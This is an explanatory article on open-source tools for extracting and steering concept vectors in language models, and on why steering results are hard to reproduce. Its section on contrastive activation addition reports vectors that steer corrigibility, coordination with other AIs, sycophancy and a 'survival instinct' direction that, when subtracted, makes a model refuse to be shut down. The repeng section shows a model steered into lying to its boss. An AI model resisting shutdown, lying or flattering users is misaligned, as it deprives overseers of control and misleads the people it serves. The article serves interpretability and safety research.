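# Open-source tools for extracting and steering concept vectors in language models, and how reproducible their results are

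## What a concept vector is and how one is made

A concept vector is a direction in a language model's internal activity that researchers take to represent a concept, such as honesty, refusal or the German language. They usually find it by running the model on two sets of prompts that differ in the concept and comparing the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its answer. Steering means adding the vector to the activations while the model writes, which pushes the text towards the concept, or subtracting it, which pushes the text away. Finding the vector and steering with it both require access to the model's internals, so researchers work mostly with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

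Concept vectors are also called steering vectors, control vectors and persona vectors in papers and software, and the wider field is called representation engineering. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 130 papers in the field in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*. For high-level behaviour such as honesty or harmfulness, they counted 56 papers in which steering the model succeeded and eight in which it failed. Those counts don't measure whether a second group, starting from the same paper, would get the same vector. That depends on a series of decisions made in turning the concept into a vector, some so small that authors forget to write them down.

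### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. It turns each token into a list of numbers, a few thousand long in models of common sizes, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. (The small model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B has 28 layers.) A layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron or MLP, which works on each token position by itself. Neither part replaces the list. Each adds its output to it, so that after layer $l$ the list at token position $i$ is

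$$h_{l,i} = h_{l-1,i} + \text{attention output}_{l,i} + \text{MLP output}_{l,i}.$$

This running total is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the view of it as a communication channel between layers. A later explainer, *gears level mental models of transformer interpretability*, describes it as a vector space that all layers read from and add to, which is why steering can work by plain addition. A vector added at layer 13 stays in the total that layer 14 and all later layers read, unless one of them writes something that cancels it. Attention also draws on earlier tokens, so a change at one position can influence every later position.

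The value of the residual stream at one layer and one token position is an activation, a vector of a few thousand numbers. Software usually accesses it with a hook, a function that attaches to a layer and reads or changes its output without altering the model's code.

According to *Chat templates*, a documentation page for Hugging Face's Transformers library, a chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens, so it also needs a chat template to turn a conversation into such a sequence. The template inserts markers for who is speaking and where a message ends. These markers differ even between closely related models. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B come from the same base model, but the first encloses the user's message between an opening and a closing instruction marker, while the second puts a role marker before each message. The same question therefore reaches the two models as different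 sequences that end in different tokens.

### The two formulas

Extraction usually starts from contrast pairs, two prompts meant to differ only in the concept of interest. For honesty, the two prompts might contain the same question, once with an instruction to tell the truth and once with an instruction to lie. The researcher runs the model on both prompts, records one activation for each at the same layer, and repeats this for $N$ pairs. Writing $h(x_k^+)$ for the activation on the side of pair $k$ that has the concept and $h(x_k^-)$ for the other side, the difference in means is

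$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} h(x_k^+) \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} h(x_k^-).$$

Subtracting within each pair and then averaging gives the same vector. The prompts don't have to be paired. *Selective Steering* (2026) states the formula for two separate sets, each with its own mean. Averaging cancels out random variation between prompts but keeps any consistent difference between the two sets. If the honest prompts are all longer than the dishonest ones, the vector also includes length.

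Steering then changes each chosen activation $h$ to

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength. A positive $\alpha$ enhances the concept and a negative one suppresses it, in the convention of Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *EasySteer*, a steering library built on a fast inference engine.

Im and Li (2025) give a mathematical justification for the plain average in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*. They look for the single vector $v$ that, when added to every negative activation, minimises the average squared distance to the positive partners. If $d$ is the positive activation minus the negative one in each pair, $v$ must minimise the average of $\|d - v\|^2$, and the minimum is at the average of $d$. The difference in means is therefore optimal by this measure, but the theorem does not guarantee that the text changes in the intended way.

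The objective covers only the move from the negative group of activations to the positive group, so the resulting vector can overshoot when it is added to activations that are already positive. Im and Li found that it often harmed such cases. On test questions about corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) where the unsteered model already favoured the target answer, adding the vector lowered that answer's average probability by 44 percentage points.

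### From prompts to a layer

The formulas leave most of the procedure unspecified. Anyone applying them still has to choose the contrast prompts, the chat template, the layer and position to read from, whether to use averaging or PCA, how to scale the vector, which layers and positions to inject it at, and the injection strength.

Contrast prompts come from existing datasets, from researchers who write them by hand, or from another language model. Generating them with a model is quick, but Wehner and colleagues warn that the model's biases can enter the contrast. They prefer matched pairs to unrelated positive and negative examples because a pair keeps more of the other features constant. One common format, used in contrastive activation addition, poses a question with two answers labelled A and B and appends one of the letters. If the honest answer is always A, the vector will also contain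 the difference between the letters, so the order of the answers has to vary. The model being steered must also have learned something about the concept. For example, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reports a first attempt with Turkish, of which the model had learned little, before arriving at a vector for answering in German.

The first choices are whether to apply the chat template and what to put in the system message, the instruction that usually opens a conversation. Settings that seem minor can also change which token a script reads. In the Transformers library, the add_generation_prompt option appends the marker that opens the assistant's reply. For models that have such a marker, the last token of the prompt belongs to it when the option is on and to the end of the user's message when it is off. Hugging Face also warns that if a script formats text first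 and tokenises it later, the tokeniser may insert special tokens that the template has already supplied. An extra token at the start shifts every later token by one position, so a script that counts positions from the beginning reads the wrong token.

The read position is the token, or the set of tokens, at which the script records activations. Practice varies a great deal:

- *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) uses the last token before the answer begins, when the model has processed the full instruction.
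- *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) takes its candidates from the tokens of the chat template, because every prompt contains them whatever its length.
- *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* uses the second-to-last token of the response.
- *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) averages over the stretches of text that annotators marked as showing a given behaviour, such as backtracking, together with the token before each stretch.
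- *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) averages over the whole sequence, which worked better there than the last token alone.

There is a sensible reason for each of these, and Wehner and colleagues found no clearly best option in the literature. A paper that reports only "the last token" is hard to reproduce, because that could mean a question mark, an end-of-message marker or the final piece of the assistant marker. If a script processes several prompts at once and pads the shorter ones on the right to equal length, the last token could even be filler.

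Every layer yields its own candidate vector. A common practice is to compute all of them and keep the one that steers best, and some researchers search over layers and read positions together. The search is then part of the method, because different test questions or a different score may lead to a different layer. Middle layers tend to do well; Im and Li chose layer 13 of a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. They also compared four places within a layer, before and after the additions that follow attention and the MLP, so a layer number alone doesn't identify where the activation came from. Layer numbering also varies between codebases. Some code stores the input embedding as entry 0 of its list of activations, which puts the first layer's output at entry 1, while code that attaches hooks directly to the layers calls that same layer 0.

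### Averaging or PCA: an example by hand

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, called the first principal component. PCA extraction uses this direction as the concept vector. The points may be activations or, as in much work on representation engineering, the differences within contrast pairs. Standard PCA first subtracts the average of the points, a step called centring. When the points are pair differences, centring removes the difference in means, which the difference-in-means method uses as the concept vector.

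Suppose a model has a residual stream of two numbers, and three contrast pairs give the differences (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, 3). Their mean is (3, 1). The first number is the same in all three differences, while the second varies.

PCA without centring looks for the unit vector $u$ that makes the sum of the squared projections $(d_k \cdot u)^2$ as large as possible. This is the leading eigenvector of the matrix

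$$\sum_k d_k d_k^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 27 & 9 \\ 9 & 11 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The largest eigenvalue is about 31.0, and its eigenvector is about (0.91, 0.41). The cosine between this eigenvector and the mean is 0.99, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle, so either method would work.

Centring first means subtracting the mean, (3, 1), from each difference, which leaves (0, 0), (0, −2) and (0, 2). The first number, which was the same for every pair, is now zero, so only the second varies. PCA then returns (0, 1), whose cosine with the mean is only 0.32, an angle of about 72 degrees. This vector reflects how the pairs differ from one another and loses most of what they have in common.

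Reversing the order of subtraction for some pairs can make the centred version work. If the script computes negative minus positive for the second pair, instead of positive minus negative, the difference (3, −1) becomes (−3, 1). The mean of the three differences is now (1, 1.67), and centring leaves (2, −0.67), (−4, −0.67) and (2, 1.33). Most of the variation is now in the first number, because the shared difference of 3 appears as both 3 and −3. PCA gives about (0.98, 0.18), which has a cosine of 0.99 with the original mean.

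| Calculation on the same three pairs | Direction at unit length | Cosine with the mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | (0.95, 0.32) | 1.00 |
| PCA without centring | (0.91, 0.41) | 0.99 |
| PCA with centring | (0, 1) | 0.32 |
| PCA with centring, second pair flipped | (0.98, 0.18) | 0.99 |

A script that randomly swaps the two prompts in some pairs can therefore produce a good vector where the same script without the swap fails. The phrase "the first principal component of the differences" describes both scripts.

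Xu and colleagues define two PCA variants that show the same ambiguity. The first subtracts the midpoint of each pair from both members, leaving half the difference and its negative, $d/2$ and $-d/2$. These points already average to zero, so further centring changes nothing, and the result in the example is (0.91, 0.41). The second applies PCA directly to the differences, so its result depends on whether the PCA routine centres its input.

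Im and Li argue against using PCA on differences by considering an ideal case in which every pair differs by the same vector. The differences then have no variance, so there is no first principal component. This is true only if the differences are centred first; without centring, PCA would return the shared direction. The objection still matters in practice because centring is standard, and in Im and Li's plots of real activations the PCA vector was nearly perpendicular to the direction in which positive and negative examples differed. Wehner and colleagues found seven papers that compared ways of calculating the vector, and difference in means did best in six.

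PCA also doesn't determine the vector's sign. If $v$ is a principal component, so is $-v$, and which one a program returns is arbitrary. Without a rule for choosing the sign, a positive strength may suppress the concept. Xu and colleagues project the positive and negative activations onto the component and reverse it if the positive ones have a lower average projection. This is equivalent to reversing the component when its dot product with the difference in means is negative.

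The rule is sound but can be fragile when the two directions are far apart. In the example, the centred component (0, 1) passes the check. If the third difference were (3, −1) instead of (3, 3), the mean would move from (3, 1) to (3, −0.33), a turn of about 25 degrees. The centred component would still be vertical, but the check would now reverse it to (0, −1), so changing one pair out of three would reverse the finished vector.

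### Scaling, strength and injection

Researchers treat the length of a difference-in-means vector in different ways. Some keep the original length. Others scale the vector to length 1, which *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* does so that $\alpha$ alone sets the size of the intervention. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* instead scales each vector to the length of the mean activation at its layer.

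The same strength changes the activation by a different amount under each convention. The mean difference (3, 1) has length $\sqrt{10}$, about 3.16. With $\alpha = 2$, the unscaled vector adds (6, 2), which has length 6.32, and the unit-length version adds about (1.90, 0.63), which has length 2. If the activation at that point is (4, 3), with length 5, the unscaled version adds a vector longer than the activation and moves it to (10, 5), while the unit-length version moves it to about (5.90, 3.63). The unit-length version would need a strength of 6.32 to match the unscaled vector at strength 2. Under the third convention, with a mean activation of length 5, strength 2 would add a vector of length 10.

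This complicates comparisons between methods. In Im and Li's tests, the PCA vectors have length 1 and the difference in means keeps its own length, but both are multiplied by the same list of strengths, from 0.5 to 3. On the corrigibility questions, the target answer had an average probability of 86 per cent with the difference in means and 64 per cent with PCA on differences. Judging by the plots, much of that gap probably comes from direction, but some may arise because the scaled PCA vector could never be longer than 3. Im and Li attribute the weaker results of a third method, which takes its vector from a trained classifier, to a small scale.

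The last choices are the layers and token positions at which to add the vector. Many researchers inject at one layer, others at several or all. Because the residual stream is a running sum, adding $\alpha v$ at three layers contributes $3\alpha v$ to the input of later layers, plus any changes it causes in the layers' own outputs. Researchers can add the vector at every token the model generates, only at the last token of the prompt, or at other chosen tokens. Wehner and colleagues report that the effect of a single injection fades as the text goes on and that steering at every step is generally more effective, though injecting only at the first token does less damage to the quality of the text. The best position may also depend on the material. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* compared several positions on mathematics questions and found that the best one varied by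 language.

The size of a steering vector relative to the activation also depends on the token position where it is added. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports that the length of activations varies strongly with position in the prompt. In Llama and Qwen models, the first token stands out especially because it is an attention sink, a position that attracts attention more or less regardless of its content. Across generated tokens, lengths are nearly constant in most instruction-tuned models. A vector added at a fixed strength is therefore a fairly steady fraction of the activation during generation, but a much less predictable one when the script also adds it to the prompt.

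### Three senses of reproducing a result

With so many choices in play, "we reproduced the result" can describe three rather different achievements.

Rerunning the released code on the same model with the same prompts should produce almost exactly the same vector, because the code fixes every choice, including those the paper never mentions. The steered text may still vary if the model samples its words at random. A match confirms that the published numbers come from the published code, but it doesn't test the paper's description of the method, and the rerun will repeat any mistakes in the code.

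Someone can instead write new code for the same model from the method's description, guessing wherever the description leaves a gap. Two teams that read "first principal component of the pair differences" in the example above may get (0.91, 0.41) and (0, 1), which are about 66 degrees apart, even though both followed the text. Because they used the same model, they can compare their vectors directly by cosine and length, and trace a mismatch to a particular choice before looking at any steered output.

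The third task is to repeat the finding on another model. The second model has its own activation space, often with a different number of dimensions, so there is no original vector to match, and "layer 13" and "strength 2" have no obvious counterparts. Only the claim can carry over, for instance that adding an honesty vector makes answers more truthful. If the effect doesn't appear, the finding may be peculiar to the first model, or the new layer and strength may be poorly chosen. To tell which, the second team needs the rule the first team used to choose its layer and strength, because the chosen values alone are of little help in running the same search on a new model.

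## The first research code: activation addition, representation engineering and contrastive activation addition

Later steering tools took much of their code and many of their conventions from three 2023 research projects. Activation addition builds a vector from one pair of prompts, representation engineering popularised PCA over many pairs, and contrastive activation addition averages over hundreds of multiple-choice questions. All three add a vector to the residual stream, but they read it from different tokens and add it in different places.

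### Activation addition: one pair of prompts

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*, worked mainly with GPT-2-XL, an open-weight model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. It is not a chat model, so there is no chat template to worry about. The user picks two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", a layer and a strength. The code pads the shorter prompt on the right until both have the same number of tokens, runs the model on each, and records the residual stream just before the chosen layer at every token position. It subtracts the second record from the first. Then it runs the user's own prompt up to the same layer, adds the differences to the first few positions, and lets the model carry on:

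$$h'_{l,i} = h_{l,i} + c\,\big(h^{+}_{l,i} - h^{-}_{l,i}\big), \qquad i = 1, \dots, T.$$

Here $h_{l,i}$ is the input to layer $l$ at position $i$, $c$ is the strength and $T$ is the number of tokens in the padded pair. The method does not average over positions, so the "steering vector" is a list of vectors, one per token.

With short prompts, the intervention directly changes only a few positions. The tokeniser puts the same end-of-text marker in front of "Love" and "Hate", so the difference is zero at the first position and nonzero only at the second. When the user's prompt is "I hate you because", the code adds this difference only at the word "I". Attention carries the effect to later tokens, and the model writes something affectionate. "Anger" and "Calm" split into two tokens each, so one position receives the difference between "Ang" and "Cal" and the next receives the difference between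 "er" and "m".

Turner and colleagues had good results padding with whitespace. When they needed a neutral second prompt, repeated spaces worked best and the end-of-text token worked notably badly.

Capital letters and spaces can also determine whether a vector works. GPT-2 usually has separate tokens for a word with and without a space before it. "Anger" minus "Calm" at layer 20 with strength 10 made the text angrier, but the lower-case pair had little effect at the same strength, and the team ruled out a shorter vector as the reason. The paper capitalizes this pair in its examples but not in an appendix on vector length, so someone copying from the appendix could use the version that has little effect.

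The best layer and strength varied by concept. Turner and colleagues added a vector for praise at layer 6 with strength 15 and one for conspiracy theories at layer 23 with strength 1. They found these values by grid search, usually over layers 6 to 24 and strengths 3 to 20, and acknowledge that they don't have complete statistics for the search. At strength 1, the difference vector for anger is already about as long as the activation it is added to, so at strength 10 it is nearly ten times as long.

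Except when testing other positions, they always started the addition at the first token. With a wedding vector at layer 6 and 100 completions per setting, completions averaged 0.70 wedding words when the vector was added at the front of the prompt, 0.81 in the middle and 0.87 at the end. Adding it at the end also produced broken grammar, because the last position of the prompt produces the first new token and the model has little chance to recover from a change made there.

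### What the activation addition results showed

The clearest result was in steering the topic of completions. With the vector added at layer 6, where it worked best, more than 90 per cent of completions contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2 per cent without steering. The vector also worked at the first layer, but its effect weakened after layer 6.

The effects on sentiment and toxicity were smaller. On film reviews, the "Love" minus "Hate" vector raised the share of negative prompts that received a positive continuation from 41.7 to 66.9 per cent in Llama-3-8B. For OPT-6.7B, an older open-weight model, an appendix gives the gain as 21 percentage points, but the results table shows a rise from 44.5 to 56.4 per cent, or about 12 points.

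These figures are hard to compare with those of rival methods because the sampling settings differed. Turner and colleagues used a repetition penalty and a top-p of 0.3, which limits the model to its most probable words, while the other groups' results in the same table used a top-p of 1.0 and no penalty. Turner's team also reran the unsteered OPT baseline and could not match the published result. They found positive continuations consistently easier to get than negative ones, whereas the earlier paper had reported similar rates for both.

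A later revision of the paper suggests how much such settings matter. In the earlier version, the love vector lowered toxicity in Llama-3-8B from 0.114 to 0.108, a drop of 5 per cent. In the revision, which used a top-p of 1.0 and a larger sample of prompts, toxicity in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model fell from 0.127 to 0.101, or 20 per cent. Several things changed at once, so the difference can't be attributed to any one of them. The revision also withdrew the claim to the best results in the field. A rival method reached 0.090 on the same prompts, and on a second dataset activation addition reduced toxicity by only 6 per cent and made the text much less fluent.

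To check its results, the team had a colleague who didn't know its sampling settings choose the best ones for the unsteered model. All the team's qualitative examples still worked when rerun with his settings, though each demonstration shows the most striking of three completions. On another model, Llama-1-13B, most of the examples worked, but the anger vector failed, as did one meant to stop the model talking about people getting hurt and one meant to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. An early outside user who got the code running on GPT-J-6B reported that he was still looking for a strength and position that would reproduce the love vector's effect.

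### Representation engineering: PCA over many pairs

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) had the broader aim of studying models through whole patterns of activation, rather than single neurons or circuits, and using those patterns to monitor and control models. Their test cases included honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. They gave the field its name, and work in this tradition usually applies PCA to the differences within contrast pairs. They also tested the plain difference in means, so "we used representation engineering" does not specify which formula produced a vector.

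Other projects have since incorporated the code. The steering library repeng (Vogel, 2024) includes some of it, and the PandaGuard toolkit includes an adapted version (Floyed, 2024, *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.repe_utils.rep_readers*). The PandaGuard file imports the PCA class from scikit-learn, a standard Python machine-learning library, and that class always centres its input.

Centring makes the order of the prompts within each pair important, as in the hand-worked example earlier. It is possible to calculate how important. Suppose that every pair has the same true difference $m$ and that the script reverses a fraction $q$ of the pairs before subtracting. The differences are then $m$ or $-m$, their average is $(1-2q)\,m$, and after centring the variance along $m$ is

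$$\big(1-(1-2q)^2\big)\,\|m\|^2 = 4q(1-q)\,\|m\|^2.$$

If the script reverses no pairs, none of the shared difference remains. Reversing a tenth of them keeps 36 per cent of it, and reversing half keeps all of it. Anyone reusing such PCA code should therefore look for a shuffle in the step that prepares the pairs and record the random seed, which determines which pairs the script reverses.

Shuffling also makes the sign harder to determine. If the script has reversed half the pairs, the average of the stored differences is close to zero and doesn't indicate which end of the component is positive. The code has to label which prompt in each pair expressed the concept. With those labels, it can apply the projection rule described earlier. Floyed includes a function for the projection.

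For steering, the adapted code puts a wrapper around part of the model. Floyed's companion file, *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.repe_utils.rep_control_reading_vec* (2024), defines a class that replaces a transformer block and holds the vector to add, a mask and a token position. Later libraries mostly use hooks instead. The wrapper can also go around a component inside a block. In a Llama-style layer, the MLP's output goes straight into the residual stream, so adding a vector there has the same effect as adding it to the output of the whole layer. The attention output joins the stream earlier, so a vector added there also reaches the same layer's MLP and may change its output. Two people could therefore report the same vector, layer and strength but run different interventions because they wrapped different components.

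If the user wraps several layers, a report on the experiment needs to list every layer and the strength used at each, because "steered the middle layers" could mean five additions or fifteen.

### Contrastive activation addition: answers A and B

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, thought that one prompt pair was too noisy a basis for a vector. (The conference record lists the first author under another surname, so citations to Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues refer to the same paper.) They used Llama 2 Chat, a family of open-weight chat models, in its 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions, and went through these steps:

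1. Take a multiple-choice question with two answers, one of which shows the behaviour. For corrigibility, the model hears that its developers want to change how it speaks and can consent or refuse.
2. Put the question inside Llama 2's instruction markers and make two copies. Append the letter of the matching answer to one copy and the other letter to the second.
3. Record the residual stream at the letter, and average the differences over all questions.
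4. Rescale the vectors so that every behaviour's vector has a comparable length.
5. Add the vector, times a multiplier, at every token position after the user's prompt.

The pairs differ in a single token, which removes most accidental differences in wording. The code reads the model's activations before it has written a sycophantic or corrigible sentence, so the method relies on the letter token carrying information about the answer it stands for. Panickssery and colleagues supported this assumption by letting the model continue after each letter, and found that it usually went on to justify the answer that letter stood for.

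They also plotted the activations, which always separated by letter (A or B). Separation by behaviour appeared about a third of the way through the model, and for refusal it appeared suddenly at layer 10 of the 7B model.

The datasets ranged from 290 questions for corrigibility to 1,000 each for hallucination and sycophancy, with 50 more for testing each behaviour. Most came from a collection of evaluation questions published by Anthropic. GPT-4 wrote the hallucination and refusal questions.

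The team chose a layer by trying each one with multipliers of −1 and 1 and measuring the change on the test questions. Layer 13 and its neighbours worked best in the 7B model, and layer 14 or 15 usually worked best in the 13B model. The team reported results on the same 50 questions, which makes the chosen layer look a little better than it would on new questions. The bias is probably small, because the curves for all seven behaviours peaked at nearly the same layer.

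Another problem is that activation vectors grow in magnitude from layer to layer. The team deliberately kept these differences in the steering vectors, so a multiplier of 1 was a different intervention at layer 5 than at layer 25. They acknowledge that a different layer might have worked best with another multiplier.

The results below are for the 7B model at layer 13. The multiple-choice figures are the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour. GPT-4 rated the open-ended answers, and higher ratings mean more of the behaviour.

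| Behaviour | Multiple choice at −1 / 0 / +1 | Open-ended at −1 / 0 / +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.15 / 0.30 / 0.75 | 0.58 / 0.26 / 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | 0.20 / 0.64 / 0.91 | 2.30 / 2.82 / 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.39 / 0.81 / 0.90 | 2.60 / 3.28 / 3.84 |
| Myopic reward | 0.40 / 0.75 / 0.73 | 0.20 / 1.65 / 4.38 |
| Survival instinct | 0.27 / 0.34 / 0.62 | 4.28 / 4.75 / 5.66 |
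| Sycophancy | 0.54 / 0.69 / 0.62 | 0.26 / 0.58 / 1.26 |
| Refusal | 0.42 / 0.74 / 0.89 | 4.60 / 4.62 / 4.62 |

The corrigibility vector worked convincingly on both the multiple-choice and open-ended tests. The refusal vector changed the multiple-choice answers a good deal but hardly changed the open-ended ratings. Adding the sycophancy or myopia vector slightly lowered the multiple-choice score it should have raised, so Panickssery and colleagues overstate their results when they write that the method consistently steered every behaviour.

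The survival-instinct vector in the table points in the opposite direction from what its name suggests. In the paper's example, adding the vector makes the model accept being unplugged, and subtracting it makes the model refuse. The rating instructions likewise give 10 points for complete comfort with shutdown. Someone who downloaded the vector and relied on its name would therefore steer the model the wrong way.

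Steering had modest side effects on general knowledge. On a two-choice version of MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, the 13B model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with the various vectors. Larger multipliers worsened open-ended text, so the team limited the range of multipliers it used.

The team also added the vectors from layer 13 at other layers. They still worked, and at some earlier layers they worked better than at layer 13, but the effect dropped steeply around layer 17. Vectors from the base model, before chat training, also steered the chat model, especially between layers 10 and 15. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that two teams have the same vector, because a second team could extract from the wrong layer or the wrong version of the model and still see the text change as expected.

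### Gaps that only the code can fill

The contrastive activation addition paper leaves several small implementation details unspecified. The team appended the answer letter in parentheses, so if a script adds the closing parenthesis and reads the last token, it records the activation at the parenthesis instead of the letter. The paper also doesn't specify whether "layer 13" means the input or the output of that layer, whereas activation addition explicitly uses the input.

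Adding the vector "after the user's prompt" requires care about where to start, because a language model predicts each token from the position before it. If the code starts at the first token the model generates, the model has already predicted that token without steering. This hardly matters in open-ended text, but in a multiple-choice test where the first generated token is the answer letter, steering would have no effect on the answer. For such a test, the code has to add the vector at the last token before the answer.

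The paper also does not give the common length to which the team rescaled the vectors. If they used the average length across the seven behaviours, a multiplier of 1 for sycophancy depends on the lengths of the other six vectors. Someone who extracts only the sycophancy vector, with the right questions and layer, would get the right direction but could not recover the strength.

Panickssery and colleagues summarize activation addition as adding the vector at the first token position, but the method adds a different vector at each of several positions. In the GPT-2-XL examples the first of these vectors is always zero, so code written from the summary alone could add nothing.

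### Sycophancy through all three recipes

The methods can differ widely on a single concept, such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. For activation addition, one might choose the prompts "I agree with everything you say" and "I tell you when you are wrong". Each word is a single token in GPT-2, so the first prompt has six tokens and the second has seven. The code would subtract the activations at "tell" from those at "agree", "you" from "with", "when" from "everything" and so on, ending with "wrong" from a padding space. The differences would partly reflect sycophancy, but much of what they capture would be the specific words and their order, and a paraphrase would give different vectors at every position after the first word.

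A representation-engineering version could ask the model the same few hundred questions twice, once with an instruction to flatter the user and once with an instruction to be frank, and apply PCA to the differences in activations. The result would describe the internal state of a model told to flatter, which may differ from that of a model flattering someone unprompted.

Panickssery and colleagues used questions in which the user first states an identity or opinion. In one, a Sikh user describes his commitment to his faith and asks which of two statements about religion the model agrees with. The sycophantic answer is the one that fits what the user has said about himself. The vector therefore represents having just picked the agreeable option. The team tested it on different material, such as a user's belief in the healing power of crystals.

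Much of the divergence comes from the prompts, but the calculation alone can produce a completely different vector. Suppose that a recipe uses the answer-letter questions, that $b$ is the difference in activation due to sycophancy, and that $\ell$ is the difference between the letters A and B. If the sycophantic answer is A, the pair difference is $b + \ell$. If it is B, the difference is $b - \ell$. When A is the sycophantic answer in a fraction $p$ of the questions, the difference in means is

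$$v = b + (2p - 1)\,\ell.$$

When the letters are evenly balanced, $p = 0.5$ and the letter part is zero. For example, if $b$ is (1, 0) and $\ell$ is (0, 2), a balanced dataset gives the vector (1, 0). If A is the sycophantic answer 60 per cent of the time, the vector becomes (1, 0.4), which is about 22 degrees away from $b$.

PCA gives a different result on the same balanced data. The pair differences are (1, 2) and (1, −2). Centring removes the sycophancy component, which is 1 in both pairs, and leaves only the letter component, so PCA returns (0, 1). Reversing half the pairs at random doesn't fix this, because the letter difference is longer than the sycophancy difference and still accounts for most of the variance. If $\ell$ were (0, 0.5), PCA would return (1, 0) with the reversal and the letter direction without it. Panickssery and colleagues cite earlier research on sentiment to argue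 that PCA and the difference in means give similar vectors. In their format, whether the vectors are similar depends on how strongly the model represents the letter compared with the behaviour.

Their sycophancy results also show how hard it would be to judge a reproduction from behaviour alone. In the 7B model, adding the vector doubled the open-ended rating from 0.58 to 1.26, still close to the bottom of the scale. The multiple-choice score fell from 0.69 to 0.62 in the 7B model and from 0.63 to 0.60 in the 13B model, but with 50 questions these drops could be due to chance. The test itself may also be at fault, because after the team fine-tuned the 7B model on the sycophantic answers, the model chose them on only 44 per cent of the test questions, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, the vector had the effect they expected,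 though a weak one. Adding it lowered the 13B model's average from 0.60 to 0.57, and subtracting it raised the average to 0.62.

A second team that found no effect on the multiple-choice questions would therefore match the paper's numbers but contradict its summary. Comparing the vectors themselves would be more informative, but the published experiments used different models. Even on the same model, activation addition produces a list of vectors, and someone would have to decide which of them to compare with the single vector from the other methods.

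### The repositories today

None of this code is a general-purpose tool, and it is dated. According to ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, an index of software metadata, the repository for contrastive activation addition was created in September 2023, and one person made all 278 commits. When the index last checked, in June 2026, the repository had three open issues and had not changed since 23 May 2024. The experiments cover the 7B and 13B Llama 2 chat models and the 7B base model, so running them on a newer chat model means adapting both the instruction format and the code that reads and changes the activations.

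Turner and colleagues deposited their code in a public archive and listed the software versions they used, including PyTorch 1.13.1 and version 1.4.0 of TransformerLens, a library for inspecting the internals of language models. These version numbers help anyone rerunning the experiments, since later versions of either library may behave differently. The experiments cover GPT-2-XL, GPT-J-6B, OPT-6.7B, Llama-1-13B and Llama-3-8B. The repository was renamed from algebraic_value_editing to activation_additions, so a search for the name used in early discussions may miss it.

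The representation engineering code has an MIT licence, which lets others copy and modify it, and people now often encounter it inside another package. Vogel credits the original in repeng's notes, and Floyed does so at the top of the adapted file. When a paper cites only *Representation Engineering* for its method, any of these versions may have produced its results, so a reader who wants the same vector needs the package name and the commit.

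## repeng and llama.cpp: control vectors from persona prompts

repeng is a Python library that makes concept vectors from role-play instructions, such as one telling the model to act happy and another telling it to act sad. Theia Vogel released it in January 2024, a few months after the representation engineering paper, and calls the results control vectors. The developer of saklas, a newer steering tool listed on Ecosyste.ms, describes repeng as what most people might reach for.

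repeng can also export its vectors to GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a program that runs language models on ordinary computers, often in compressed form. A vector can therefore begin in one person's Python script and end up in another person's chat program, where the settings may be different.

### The honesty vector step by step

Vogel's (vgel's) blog post *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip* gives a complete script for an honesty vector. The script uses Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 at 16-bit precision and two personas, "honest" and "untruthful". Each prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest or untruthful person making statements about the world. The script then begins the model's answer with the opening words of a simple fact.

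Vogel took about 300 facts from the representation engineering team and cut each one at many points. The answers in the first pair stop after "The", those in the second after "The Earth", and those in the third partway through "The Earth's". Both prompts in a pair have the same opening, so only the persona differs. If each side has several personas, the script pairs them in order, the first positive with the first negative and so on, so three personas a side give three pairs for each opening.

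According to a comment in the script, it always removes the last five tokens of a fact so that the model has something to complete, but the loop removes at least six. A 15-token fact therefore yields nine pairs, while someone who rewrote the script from the comment would get ten. The script also cuts facts at token boundaries, so the same facts produce a different set of pairs on a model with another tokeniser.

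repeng runs the model on every prompt and records the residual stream at the last token, which is the last piece of the unfinished fact. It subtracts the untruthful activation from the honest one in each pair and runs PCA on the differences, separately for each layer. Vogel's log shows 31 of these fits, and the whole job took a little over a minute. The "control vector" is therefore a list of directions, one per layer.

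To test it, Vogel asked the model what it would tell its boss if it were late for work after a party and didn't want to lose its job:

| Strength | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | Apologises and blames "unforeseen circumstances" |
| 2 | Promises to be honest and explain the situation |
| 3 | Repeats itself about a global pandemic |
| −0.3 | Gives a slightly sanitised but essentially true account |
| −1.5 | Claims that the party was a work event |
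| −2 | Claims that the sky was green |

The useful range of steering strengths is narrow and depends on the generation settings. The model always took its most probable next token, and Vogel applied a repetition penalty of 1.1 to reduce glitches from steering. Without the penalty, the text might break down at a lower strength. Vogel shows only one answer per strength and doesn't score them, so the examples aren't enough to tell how reliable the effect is.

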